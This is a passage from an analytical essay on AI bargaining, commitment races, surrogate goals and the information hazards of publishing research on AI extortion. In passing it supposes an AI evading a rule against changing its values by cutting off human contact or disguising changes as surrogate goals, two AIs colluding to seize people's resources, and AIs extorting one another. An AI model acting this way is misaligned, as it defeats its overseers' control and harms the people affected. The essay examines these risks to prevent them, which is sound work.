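A commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before the others do, could end the chance to intervene early. Kokotajlo's earlier essay *The Commitment Races problem* traces these races to two traits of agents that care only about consequences. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to a credible threat, however unfair, whenever resisting would be worse for them.

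Whether an AI commits "first" here depends on how much each AI knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If one AI commits in January and another commits in March without having learned of it, the January commitment had no influence on the March one.

Even AIs that intend to be fair can end up at war this way. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

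Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units, the first AI has no use for more than 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two-thirds of its maximum, which is about 33 for the first and 67 for the second. If the first AI follows Nash and asks for 50, the second, judging by Kalai–Smorodinsky, sees this as bullying, which it has already committed to punishing. Someone who discovered the problem after both AIs had committed, but before they met, could do nothing about it.

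Even AIs clever enough to foresee this danger might not avoid it. Kokotajlo argues that each AI does better individually by committing sooner, although they would do better collectively if they all thought for longer. An AI that will eventually be very wise may therefore make its commitments before it is. Devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but they may not be as rare among AIs. An AI may be able to bind itself simply by altering its code, it may be harder to retaliate against, and it may not expect to meet enough other powerful agents to care about its reputation. These arguments show that a dangerous race is possible but not that it is likely, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

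AIs may also have better options than a simple race. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), divides an encounter between two AIs into two phases. The second phase, the bargaining itself, begins at time T, when each AI knows exactly which program the other has committed to. Before T, an AI can do any of the following at any moment:

- commit to some restriction on the program it will use
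- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other AI's commitments
- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments

Since the restrictions can be partial, an AI could commit early to a general principle such as impartiality and work out the details later, which reduces the pressure to settle everything at once. But the window for intervening can then close in stages before T, because even a simple promise never to accept less than 50% rules out some later agreements. An AI may also close its channel to show that its rival cannot influence it. If both AIs do this, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

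Such mistakes could last a long time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' commitments could leave people with no recourse in high-stakes situations. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how AGI could preserve a goal for longer than any human institution has. With written rules, later generations have to guess what the writers would have wanted in a new situation, whereas a preserved AI mind could give a mostly unambiguous answer.

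### Losing the incentive or the ability

Successors might want AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways an early decision could prevent this. In *incentive lock-out*, the AIs can still use an SPI, but at least one of them no longer has a reason to agree to it. In *implementation lock-out*, an AI can't use the SPI.

Higher demands can cause incentive lock-out. If an AI demands more because it expects a simulated war to replace any real one, its rival may refuse to take part in any simulated war to discourage such demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an AI might also expect to do better by opting out because doing so signals aggressiveness.

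Committing too late could also cause incentive lock-out. DiGiovanni notes that if giving others a reason to join turns out to be harder once somebody has moved first, an AI that waits could lose the opportunity. General advice to AIs to slow down would then be wrong for at least one kind of commitment.

In DiGiovanni's example of implementation lock-out, developers who have not thought much about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by strictly forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. This sensible rule does little harm while people are available to consult, because the AI can ask for permission to adopt a surrogate goal. Then a war between AIs kills everyone who could give permission. If another AI now threatens something the developers valued, their AI cannot redirect the threat by starting to care about something harmless, such as whether the other AI burns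 its own money.

The developers could have avoided this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to check with humans. DiGiovanni thinks the exception would add minimal misalignment risk. That seems slightly optimistic, because an AI that wanted to escape its rules would gain a motive to cut off contact with people, or to pass off some other change as a surrogate goal. The exception also wouldn't help if people were alive but too slow to respond during a fast negotiation. The developers could instead approve a particular surrogate goal in advance, but they would have to know which one would work.

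The example requires an extreme catastrophe, but the mistake is ordinary. Developers who had never heard of surrogate goals would have no reason to think of an exception, and a short warning at the right time could be enough to make them change the rule.

### Why surrogate goals may have to come first

The example of Bob and Alice shows how much the order of decisions can matter for surrogate goals. Bob's business agent treats Alice's threats to burn her own money like threats to run hostile adverts. Suppose Bob would have the agent refuse only 30% of Alice's threats without a surrogate goal, because each refusal risks real damage.

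If Bob sets the refusal rate himself before gihis agent a surrogate goal, he knows that refusals won't hurt him. He might have the agent refuse 90% of threats, which would cut Alice's chance of success from 70% to 10%. Alice would be much worse off than if surrogate goals did not exist, so she would have a reason to commit to ignoring them and keep threatening the adverts. If the agent instead acquires the surrogate goal first and then sets the rate, it cares about the burnt money as much as it would about the adverts. It therefore still refuses about 30% of threats, which gives Alice no reason to object.

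DiGiovanni says only that surrogate goals "arguably" have to come before other bargaining commitments. The case for this order is stronger if foreknowledge independence proves necessary, meaning that AIs must not raise their demands because they expect an SPI. The order also matters more if renegotiation turns out not to work because AIs can't verify exactly how others would have behaved in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might only require verifying that the other AI's goal has changed.

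An AI has to adopt a surrogate goal before it fixes its demands. If a commitment race makes AIs hurry to fix their demands, they have to adopt surrogate goals even earlier, when they and their developers know least about choosing them. One of the partial commitments in DiGiovanni's model might help. An AI could hand its later bargaining decisions to a successor that already has a surrogate goal, without fixing any demands itself.

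### Agreements that depend on ignorance

Some agreements can no longer be reached once the parties know more. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argues that today's AI developers may be better placed to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors.

AIs trained by different developers may learn different ideas of what deal is acceptable. Torges compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In research by Henrich and colleagues, average offers by Western students usually fell between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. Two AIs whose expectations differed this much could fight over an offer that one of them considered reasonable.

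The AIs could try to agree on a common standard, but every standard favours one of them, so they would have to bargain over which standard to use. Today's developers know much less about which standard would favour their own future systems. They can also see that they would all benefit from avoiding conflict, so they should find it easier to agree on any standard that avoids it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example of the same effect. Two great powers each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each has an even chance of winning, and each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally (its utility is logarithmic). The gamble is then worth only as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer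 to share the resources and have 5,000 each.

If one power later learns that it has a 95% chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units to it, and it will refuse an even split. According to the article, an even split is possible only while each side's chance is between about 8% and 92%. Some unequal deal would still benefit both powers, but the expected gain from a deal shrinks as they learn more.

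This is a problem for the argument for preparing successors, because the knowledge that helps them choose an intervention could also make it harder for them to agree on it. But not all knowledge has this effect. Both powers can learn that it is dangerous to set demands in the expectation of an SPI without either learning that it will win. Research on how bargaining fails should therefore hinder these agreements less than detailed forecasts of who will win. Agreements made while everyone is ignorant may also turn out to be unwise. Forethought's article accepts that rash early deals could do great harm, and that the means of enforcing them would be relatively untested.

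### The probability that the window is open

The earlier worked example can include the risk that the research comes too late. In that example, research raises a successor's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, which adds 10 to the expected value of the successor's decision. Let *w* be the probability that the window is still open when the research is ready. If the window has closed, the successor does nothing with or without the research, so the research adds 0. The expected gain is therefore 10*w*.

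At *w* = 0.5 the gain is 5, and at *w* = 0.1 it is 1. A low *w* makes the gain smaller but never negative. (Harmful side effects would not shrink in the same way if they happened whether or not the window closed.)

But the researchers could have spent the same effort on something else. If that alternative is worth 3, the research is the better choice only when 10*w* is greater than 3, so *w* must exceed 0.3.

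How quickly the research has to be ready depends on how quickly the window is closing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an open window has a 20% chance of closing each year:

| Years until the research is ready | *w* | Gain from the research | Gain minus the alternative worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.0 | +5.0 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 5.1 | +2.1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

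At 20% a year, the research is worth doing if it takes five years but not if it takes seven. At 40% a year, it would have to be ready in a little over two years.

Nobody knows the real rate, and the evidence may not justify a single figure for *w*. Someone who considers any value from 0.1 to 0.7 admissible would put the gain from the research between 1 and 7. They could be sure the research was better than doing nothing, but by DiGiovanni's rule they could not say whether it was better than the alternative worth 3. Uncertainty about timing therefore brings back some of the incomparability that the example seemed to avoid.

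### Fast AI progress and faster research

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive give a rough idea of how long the chance to intervene might last. In 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI causes either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their later *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what they think should happen instead. As Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work, instead of within the next few years.

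The plan is only a recommendation, so it is safer to assume the shorter period when deciding what to research. Kokotajlo's earlier argument implies that the chance to intervene could also close before superintelligence arrives, perhaps when less capable AIs make their first lasting commitments.

The pace of AI progress also makes a long research programme look risky. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, the best models would become sixteen times as efficient at choosing AI experiments within a year, and Cooper and colleagues expect models to start matching expert judges of arguments in 2027. Anyone starting a five-year project should expect AI to be very different by the end of it, though neither result is a forecast of when AIs will begin to make binding commitments.

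The same progress would help successors do their own research faster. If AI doubled the speed of everything, *w* would not change. For example, if a project takes four years and the window has a 20% chance of closing each year, *w* is 0.41. At double speed, the window would have a 36% chance of closing each year, but the project would take only two years, so *w* would still be 0.41.

But AI is unlikely to speed up every part of the research equally. Suppose it speeds up two of the four years of work by a factor of four and doesn't affect the other two. The project now takes two and a half years, and *w* falls to 0.33. Even if AI could do the accelerated half instantly, *w* would only return to 0.41.

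So the slowest part of the work largely determines whether successors will be in time. Progress can be uneven even within research that is easy to check. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the models' efficiency improved much faster than the quality of their final results. Some steps also depend on people. Somebody has to persuade an AI company that a rule is dangerous, and the company has to agree on a change and test it. People who want to help successors would do well to start with these steps.

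### Waiting for cheaper tools

If AI will soon be able to do the research with much less time and labor, it might be better to wait. Suppose a project would take researchers two years if they began now. With the window closing at 20% a year, *w* would be 0.64 and the gain 6.4. The researchers could instead spend those two years on the other work worth 3, and a year from now give the project to an AI that finishes it in three months. The results would then arrive after 15 months, when *w* is 0.76, and the gain would be about 7.6, plus the 3 from the other work.

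Waiting is clearly better if the AI can do the project. If it can't, the researchers get only the 3. They should therefore wait if they think the AI has more than about a 45% chance of succeeding, since 3 + 7.6 × 0.45 is about 6.4. For a well-specified theorem the chance is probably much higher than that, so there is little reason to spend two years proving it now.

Waiting makes less sense for other work. This year, an AI company may write rules about value changes for its next model, and an easier analysis of those rules next year would come too late to influence them. It also doesn't make sense to wait for a tool that will exist only if somebody works on it now. For example, successors might need expert-rated arguments about SPIs to use AI well on the subject. General AI progress will happen without help from researchers on AI conflict, but nobody else is likely to collect these arguments.

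### Safeguards that keep the option open

Researchers can also try to raise *w* itself. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but not that this is overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or people could rule them out by mistake. Some of those mistakes may be easy to prevent. Besides the exception to the ban on value changes, DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could include good material about SPIs in their training data. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk also hope to turn a collection of lock-out scenarios into a checklist of simple risk factors that people and AIs could consult before making a commitment.

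The Center plans to present the case to technical staff at AI companies who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments but may not know the relevant game theory. For now it does not intend to ask for expensive or far-reaching changes. DiGiovanni admits that a checklist may be the wrong tool if most of the risk comes not from oversights but from the pressure to commit first, which is hard to relieve. Keeping an option open also does not guarantee that anyone will use it before a conflict starts.

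*How to Make the Future Better* recommends a broader version of the same approach, which is to delay events that could force civilisation onto one trajectory. Safeguards for SPIs are much narrower and should be easier to achieve.

The worked example can also show what a safeguard is worth. When the window is open, a decision by a successor with an accuracy of 0.9 is worth between 20 and 60, depending on how likely the intervention is to turn out well. A safeguard that raised *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 would add a tenth of that, or between 2 and 6. The research adds 5 when *w* is 0.5, so the two have similar value. Each also makes the other more useful, since knowledge is worth more if successors can act on it.

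But if the successor's accuracy is only 0.6, the decision is worth between −10 and +30, and the same safeguard changes the expected value by between −1 and +3. Keeping the window open could then do harm, because it would let successors act on poor judgement.

A safeguard at an AI company is also a direct intervention, because it changes how AI systems behave now, before successors know more. Its supporters therefore have to show that it would do more good than harm, as they would for commitment technology. For instance, developers who learn about lock-out might discourage their AIs from making any early commitments, including a surrogate goal that had to be adopted first. DiGiovanni accepts that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large negative side effects. That is one reason the Center tests for narrow, clear mistakes and does not try to change how AIs bargain in general.

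Safeguards are easiest to defend when a company can reverse them. If an exception to a rule about value changes turned out to be a loophole, the company could remove it from the next model. Encouraging an AI to make a binding commitment to use SPIs would be harder to justify, because the theory behind them is still changing and the commitment could remain in force after researchers found errors in the theory.

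## Whether the knowledge helps adversaries

To persuade an AI company to make room for surrogate goals, a researcher has to explain why someone might threaten its AI, which threats would probably work, and what to do about them. The first two parts would be as useful to an extortionist as to the company. The worked example has so far counted only what successors do with the research, but adversaries may use it too, and the harm they do could outweigh the gain.

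In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines the term as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the hazards he catalogues apply to research on AI conflict, though he does not estimate how common or serious they are.

### Who might misuse it

A state or a criminal group might use research on bargaining to extort concessions from AI systems or from the people who rely on them. How much the research would help depends on what the group can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. A major power with its own game theorists could probably discover the findings itself. A small gang used to be unable to apply them, but AI assistants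 may now help it do so. The same assistants may help stronger groups rediscover the findings without reading the research.

A misaligned AI might learn from this research without stealing it, because developers train models on much of what researchers publish. It could learn which commitments other AIs find credible, or what tests for dangerous bargaining behaviour measure. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that generated fake news articles. When its developers filtered the articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect than unfiltered articles.

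Secrecy does not protect against successors whose aims have changed, because they are among the people the research is for. Bostrom mentions a government that can be trusted with a database about its citizens but may leave it to a worse government. In the worked example, if the window is open with probability *w* = 0.5, the research produces an expected gain of 5 with a well-meaning successor and an expected loss of 5 with one who wants to cause harm. A 10% chance that the successor's aims have turned harmful lowers the expected gain from 5 to 4, and a 50% chance eliminates it.

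### Threats, commitments and mutual gains

Whether a finding helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how easily defenders can use it to protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because companies can often patch it within weeks and send the patch to users automatically. At the other extreme, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

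Developers need to know which threats work against AIs to prepare their systems, so this knowledge has more defensive use than a centrifuge design. But the weakness is harder to fix than a simple bug, because an agent that never gives in will suffer whatever threats people carry out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. That habit is too useful to abandon, and the same may be true of giving in to some threats.

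A defence would at least be fairly easy to distribute. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. An AI company, by contrast, can change every copy of a model that it runs itself, though not the copies of an open model that other people run. But until someone has a tested defence, detailed knowledge of effective threats probably favours attackers.

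Knowledge of commitment devices favours whoever can use them in time. An extortionist needs only one target to believe one threat. The target can use the same devices to commit to refusing, but this deters only extortionists who learn of the refusal before they commit themselves. This adds to the incentive to commit first, which drives commitment races.

Knowledge of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is harder to use against others. A renegotiation program, for example, does nothing new unless the other side has one too. But research on SPIs can produce knowledge about threats. The experiments on surrogate goals had to measure how often language models gave in to various threats, and an extortionist could use those measurements to choose a threat. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the method and the average results without the responses to each threat.

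Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws is. They wrote this in 2020 about misuse of AI in general, and set aside the other benefits of open science. Their conclusion therefore supports examining each result before publishing it, but not keeping research on AI conflict secret by default.

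### Knowledge that harms its holder

Knowledge can also harm the person who has it, even if no adversary learns anything from the research. Bostrom calls information a *commitment hazard* if it weakens its holder's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. A blackmailer can't succeed against someone who doesn't know about the threat. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't reliably swerve at the last moment, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

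The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows how this could affect an AI. Suppose driving Bob out of the market is worth $200 to Alice, and she has bound herself to spend $100 on hostile adverts if his agent refuses to withdraw. The agent gives in 70% of the time if it understands the threat, and otherwise carries on as before.

| Alice's probability that the agent understands | Chance that it gives in | Alice's expected gain from the threat |
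|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −$100 |
| 40% | 28% | −$16 |
| 60% | 42% | +$26 |
| 100% | 70% | +$110 |

Alice expects to gain from making the threat only if she thinks the agent is at least 48% likely to understand it. An agent known to understand threats is therefore worth threatening. But the agent's ignorance protects Bob only if Alice knows about it. If she wrongly assumes the agent understands, she makes the threat, the agent ignores it, and Bob suffers the adverts.

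Putting material about SPIs in AI companies' training data may have a drawback, because explaining surrogate goals requires explaining the threats they deflect, and an AI that has read a great deal about threats can't convincingly claim ignorance of them. The drawback is probably small for ordinary threats such as blackmail, which any capable AI will already have read about. It could be larger for unusual threats that an AI would not otherwise have considered. An AI that understands threats can also prepare for them, for instance by adopting a surrogate goal.

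The fear of knowing too much could also make SPIs harder to use. As described earlier, an AI might punish opponents merely for using SPIs, without reading their whole programs. DiGiovanni notes that the AI may ignore the details of those programs on purpose, because it worries that opponents would exploit its use of them.

Better predictions could also weaken deterrence. Bostrom discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of threats that leave something to chance. A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but it can threaten a skirmish that might escalate into one. Such a threat works only while nobody is sure how the leaders would react in a crisis. Research that made AIs' reactions predictable would weaken such threats, which would be good if they were used for extortion but dangerous if they were deterring an attack.

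People who hold secrets can become targets, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. If only a few researchers knew which threats worked best against leading AI systems, an adversary would have a strong reason to steal from them or pressure them.

### What a leak would cost

The worked example can also include the risk of a leak. Suppose sharing the research widely creates a 10% chance that an adversary obtains it and can use it, and that this would do between 20 and 80 units of harm. The expected harm is then between 2 and 8 units. Subtracting it from the gain of 5 at *w* = 0.5 leaves a total between +3 and −3.

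Researchers could instead share the work with a few carefully chosen people. Suppose this cuts the chance of a leak to 2% but halves the benefit, because fewer successors see the work and fewer critics find its mistakes.

| Harm if the research leaks | Value of sharing widely | Value of sharing selectively |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 − 2 = +3 | 2.5 − 0.4 = +2.1 |
| 50 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 2.5 − 1 = +1.5 |
| 80 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 2.5 − 1.6 = +0.9 |

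Selective sharing is better than doing nothing at every level of harm in this range, so it satisfies DiGiovanni's strict rule for comparing strategies. It does not clearly beat wide sharing, which is better if a leak would do less than about 31 units of harm. It is always worse than the alternative use of researchers' time that was worth 3 in the earlier example.

The positive result depends on keeping the chance of a leak very low. Above about 3%, selective sharing can do more harm than good. Suppose each person who has the research has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The total risk is about 2% with ten people, but passes 3% with sixteen and is nearly 10% with fifty. If a researcher keeps sharing the work with more colleagues, even trustworthy ones, the risk will eventually be most of what it would be if the work were shared widely.

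The chance that the window closes early matters more than it did before, because an adversary may still be able to use leaked research after successors can no longer intervene. A lower *w* therefore reduces the benefit without reducing the harm, and below about *w* = 0.32, even selective sharing can have a negative expected value. A 20% chance that the successor's aims have turned harmful has a similar effect at *w* = 0.5, lowering the expected value from between +0.9 and +2.1 to between −0.1 and +1.1.

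Publishing this knowledge does little extra harm if adversaries with capable AI will discover it anyway, but successors with capable AI may discover it too, which reduces the benefit of publishing. If each side has a 60% chance of doing so, the benefit of wide sharing falls from 5 to 2 and the expected harm falls to between 0.8 and 3.2. The total then ranges from −1.2 to +1.2, so the research matters less, but whether it helps or harms overall is as uncertain as before. The prospect of adversaries discovering it anyway supports publishing only if they are more likely than successors to do so.

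Shevlane and Dafoe add that researchers should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same result. If every team reasoned this way, the whole field would publish dangerous work, so they recommend that researchers ask which decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

### How far the replies go

DiGiovanni reasonably argues that a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research on SPIs, since they are meant to benefit every party. But an AI could still exploit the research, because "every party" covers only the parties to the bargain, and the bargain may harm other people. Suppose two AIs could seize 100 units of resources from people, and each would use up 40 units of its own to do it. If they expected to fight over the proceeds, each would get 30 on average and end up 10 worse off,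 so neither would try. If they could agree to simulate the war instead, each would get 50 and end up 10 better off, so both would have a reason to go ahead.

SPIs that leave demands unchanged should give an adversary no extra leverage. But an adversary who expects an SPI may demand more from the start, which is the moral hazard described earlier.

Surrogate goals have another weakness, because the argument that they harm nobody assumes that everything else stays the same. Before Alice can redirect her threat, she has to verify that Bob's agent treats threats to burn money like threats to run adverts. She then learns that the agent understands threats and gives in to 70% of them. If she had previously thought it only 40% likely to understand, she would have left Bob alone. Now she expects to gain about $110 from a threat. The burnt money costs Bob nothing when the agent refuses, but 70% of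 the time the agent will give up the market. Demand preservation is therefore much more reassuring about adversaries who would have made threats anyway than about those who had doubts.

As a more practical precaution, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans by default to use its benchmark of SPI research skills only internally for now, and not to offer it to AI companies as a training target. DiGiovanni is concerned that training on the benchmark could improve models' conceptual reasoning in general, which has both good and bad uses. The precaution addresses that danger but does little about extortion. The Center gives up little by taking it, since it can still use the benchmark to decide which research to delegate.

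The Center's collection of bargaining failures by current models is more sensitive, because an extortionist could search it for weaknesses. DiGiovanni suggests sharing such data with safety teams at AI companies. That makes sense for failures in a company's own model, which the company is best placed to fix. Sharing the full collection with every company would be harder to justify, particularly if the companies' AIs might later bargain with each other.

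### The dispute over AI-found cryptographic results

AI companies faced a similar choice in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to limit such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the companies appear to be continuing their tests.

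The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues for caution about disclosure but against slowing the research. She writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI labs. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that she is right.

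Her argument applies less well to AI conflict at present. Many capable people are already trying to break encryption, whereas very few study how AIs might threaten each other. Adversaries may not be looking yet, and publicity could prompt them to start. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and warns that clumsy secrecy can create one too, because an obvious attempt to hide an idea suggests that it is valuable. Goldwasser's argument will become stronger for AI conflict as AI makes independent discovery easier.

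Defenders of encryption can also switch to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, so Anthropic and OpenAI could give useful advice without revealing their methods. No tested standard exists for bargaining between AIs. A company that learned only that its model was vulnerable to some unspecified threat would not know what to change, so hiding the details would lose more of the research's benefit than it does in encryption.

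Research shared selectively can also leak. According to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Anthropic privately showed a different set of cryptographic results to several cryptographers in November, before publishing them. Rumours of a catastrophic breakthrough spread before the papers appeared. A timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* shows that one person who claimed to have been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, about 11 hours before publication. Leaking a title is less serious than leaking a method, and this leak did no obvious damage, but it is a reason to doubt that researchers can easily keep the risk of a leak at 2%.

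Disclosure is easier when nobody depends on the flawed system yet. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Similarly, if researchers find a dangerous flaw in a way of making commitments before any powerful AI has adopted it, developers can choose another. Once AIs have bound themselves with it, adversaries could learn from the same disclosure about a weakness that nobody can fix.

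## Whether preparing successors escapes the original uncertainty

Researchers can at least describe the risk of a leak in advance, but DiGiovanni's criticism of capacity building covers all side effects, including those nobody has thought of. If research for successors has large effects of unknown sign, deciding whether to do it may be as hard as the original decision about whether to develop commitment technology.

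### The view from the present

DiGiovanni accepts that saving money or doing quiet research could help successors find good interventions or carry them out better. But people deciding today whether to do the research still need reasons to expect that it would make the world better, and those reasons must rest on what they know now, not on what their successors might learn.

A formal version of the argument shows how the two points of view can come apart. Suppose people today follow a strategy *s*, and a successor then does whatever looks best. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected value of what the successor does, calculated with today's values and the successor's beliefs. An advocate of capacity building has to accept two claims:

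- Under every set of probabilities that today's evidence allows, the expected value of *s* tracks *V*(*s*).
- People today can make a reasonable estimate of *V*(*s*).

If both claims hold, giving well-meaning successors more knowledge or money should look good across the whole range of expected values that DiGiovanni calls "unawareness-inclusive expected value."

The main problem is with the first claim. Suppose the research attracts engineers who build commitment technology sooner, which leaves the world 40 units worse off. A successor who has read the research then finds an intervention worth 30 units and is right to use it. The successor sees a gain of 30, but the research has caused a net loss of 10.

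DiGiovanni gives two examples of how even cautious preparation might backfire. In the first, someone who saves money for future opportunities may inspire others to save too, so that an urgent project that would have done a lot of good goes unfunded. This is a loss even if nobody could have shown beforehand that the project was worth funding. In the second, someone spends their free time thinking about which interventions are robust instead of reading about virtue ethics. As a result, different strategies occur to them later, and they attempt something worse than they otherwise would have.

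In work on AI conflict, a theorist who spends two years on bargaining might otherwise have persuaded an AI company to drop a dangerous rule. Successors who inherit a large literature on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) may choose an SPI when a simple treaty would have worked better.

High-footprint work, such as building a movement, aims to give more power to people with the right values. But DiGiovanni points out that there are different kinds of power, including access to advanced AI, influence over armies, bargaining leverage and protection from catastrophe. An effort to increase one may reduce another. For example, helping the United States win a race to build AI might strengthen liberal democratic values while making it more likely that the winning AI is misaligned.

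DiGiovanni acknowledges that these worries can sound like quibbles, but replies that people give too much weight to intended consequences and imagine their future selves as more faithful extensions of their present selves than they are.

### A side effect of unknown sign

The running example shows how large a side effect must be to matter. Suppose that the research, besides improving a successor's accuracy, has a side effect worth between −5 and +5, and that the evidence favours no value in that range over any other.

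| Version of the example | Gain without the side effect | Total with the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Successors can certainly act | 10 | +5 to +15 |
| Successors can act half the time | 5 | 0 to +10 |
| Successors can act half the time, and researchers share selectively | 0.9 to 2.1 | −4.1 to +7.1 |
| Successors can act half the time, and researchers share widely | −3 to +3 | −8 to +8 |

The research is still worthwhile in the most favourable version of the example. In the next version, the lowest possible total is 0, and it becomes negative if the chance that successors can still act is any lower. If that chance is 40%, the total ranges from −1 to +9. Once the example includes the risk of a leak, nobody can say whether even selective sharing is better than doing nothing, although it clearly was before.

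As with commitment technology, a small bonus doesn't settle whether selective sharing has positive or negative value. If better writing added half a unit to that value, the range would be −3.6 to +7.6, which still contains zero.

Whether the research does more good than harm depends on how large its side effects are compared with the gain, and making the project smaller doesn't necessarily change that ratio. A handful of researchers probably couldn't cause a side effect of 5 units, on a scale where 100 is the value of a successful intervention, but they probably couldn't raise a successor's accuracy by ten percentage points either. If the true gain is 0.05 units, a side effect of −0.06 outweighs it. The research would have that effect if it made some other disaster, with a value of −100 units, 0.06 percentage points more likely.

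### What could justify a narrower range

The figures of −5 and +5 are invented, so a reader may fairly ask what would justify smaller ones. DiGiovanni took a similar question in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held in July 2026. A participant, posting on behalf of the AI model Claude, asked whether the range should include every probability distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out, or only those that some positive consideration supports.

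DiGiovanni adopted neither standard, and instead suggested trying to choose probabilities as someone with precise beliefs would and, whenever the choice among several distributions seems arbitrary, including them all. This need not produce a wide range. Suppose someone tosses a coin drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a counterpart equally biased towards tails. DiGiovanni agrees that the probability of heads is exactly one half, because the possibilities are symmetrical.

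Side effects of research are not symmetrical in this way, because there are specific reasons to expect both harm and benefit. But Claude then raised a good question about whether the possibility that people have overlooked a biased sample of effects justifies a limited range or an unlimited one. If the range is limited, a large enough gain in knowledge could still outweigh it.

The history of the subject may provide some evidence about the width. Another reader in the same session observed that people in effective altruism used to talk a lot about undiscovered considerations, but now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they were discussing in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that many reversals came from understanding a known risk in more detail. People suspected early on that warnings about AI might attract the wrong kind of interest, but they arguably gave this too little weight because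 they couldn't picture how it would happen. Similarly, researchers studying AI conflict have already named moral hazard, leaks and collusion as risks, but they may still misjudge how serious each is.

Researchers could also narrow the range by choosing a suitable comparison. Suppose a theorist would otherwise write equally technical papers on auctions for much the same readers. The unknown effects of employing a theorist, attracting students and adding text to AI training data would then occur either way. Since DiGiovanni's rule compares options under one set of probabilities at a time, these shared effects cancel out, leaving only effects specific to the subject, such as giving people ideas about how AIs might threaten each other. This comparison may show that work on AI conflict is better than work on auctions, but not that either is better than doing nothing.

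Isolation would have a similar effect. Elliott Thornley, who won the 2026 competition for critiques of the case for cluelessness, imagined someone trapped in a box. In the discussion thread of *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, DiGiovanni thought it would be possible to compare actions on impartial grounds in that situation, but couldn't think of a real case like it. Isolated research would have few side effects, but successors couldn't use it.

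Better theory might eventually help, though DiGiovanni thinks it would have to meet a very high standard. In the July session, DiGiovanni guessed that people are getting slightly better at reasoning about the far future because AI progress shows them more of the forces at work. But even if AI systems could forecast accurately several years ahead, that would not show that they could forecast everything that matters to an impartial altruist. Some of the relevant facts may be permanently unknowable, perhaps even to sufficiently advanced AI.

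### Free information and Good's theorem

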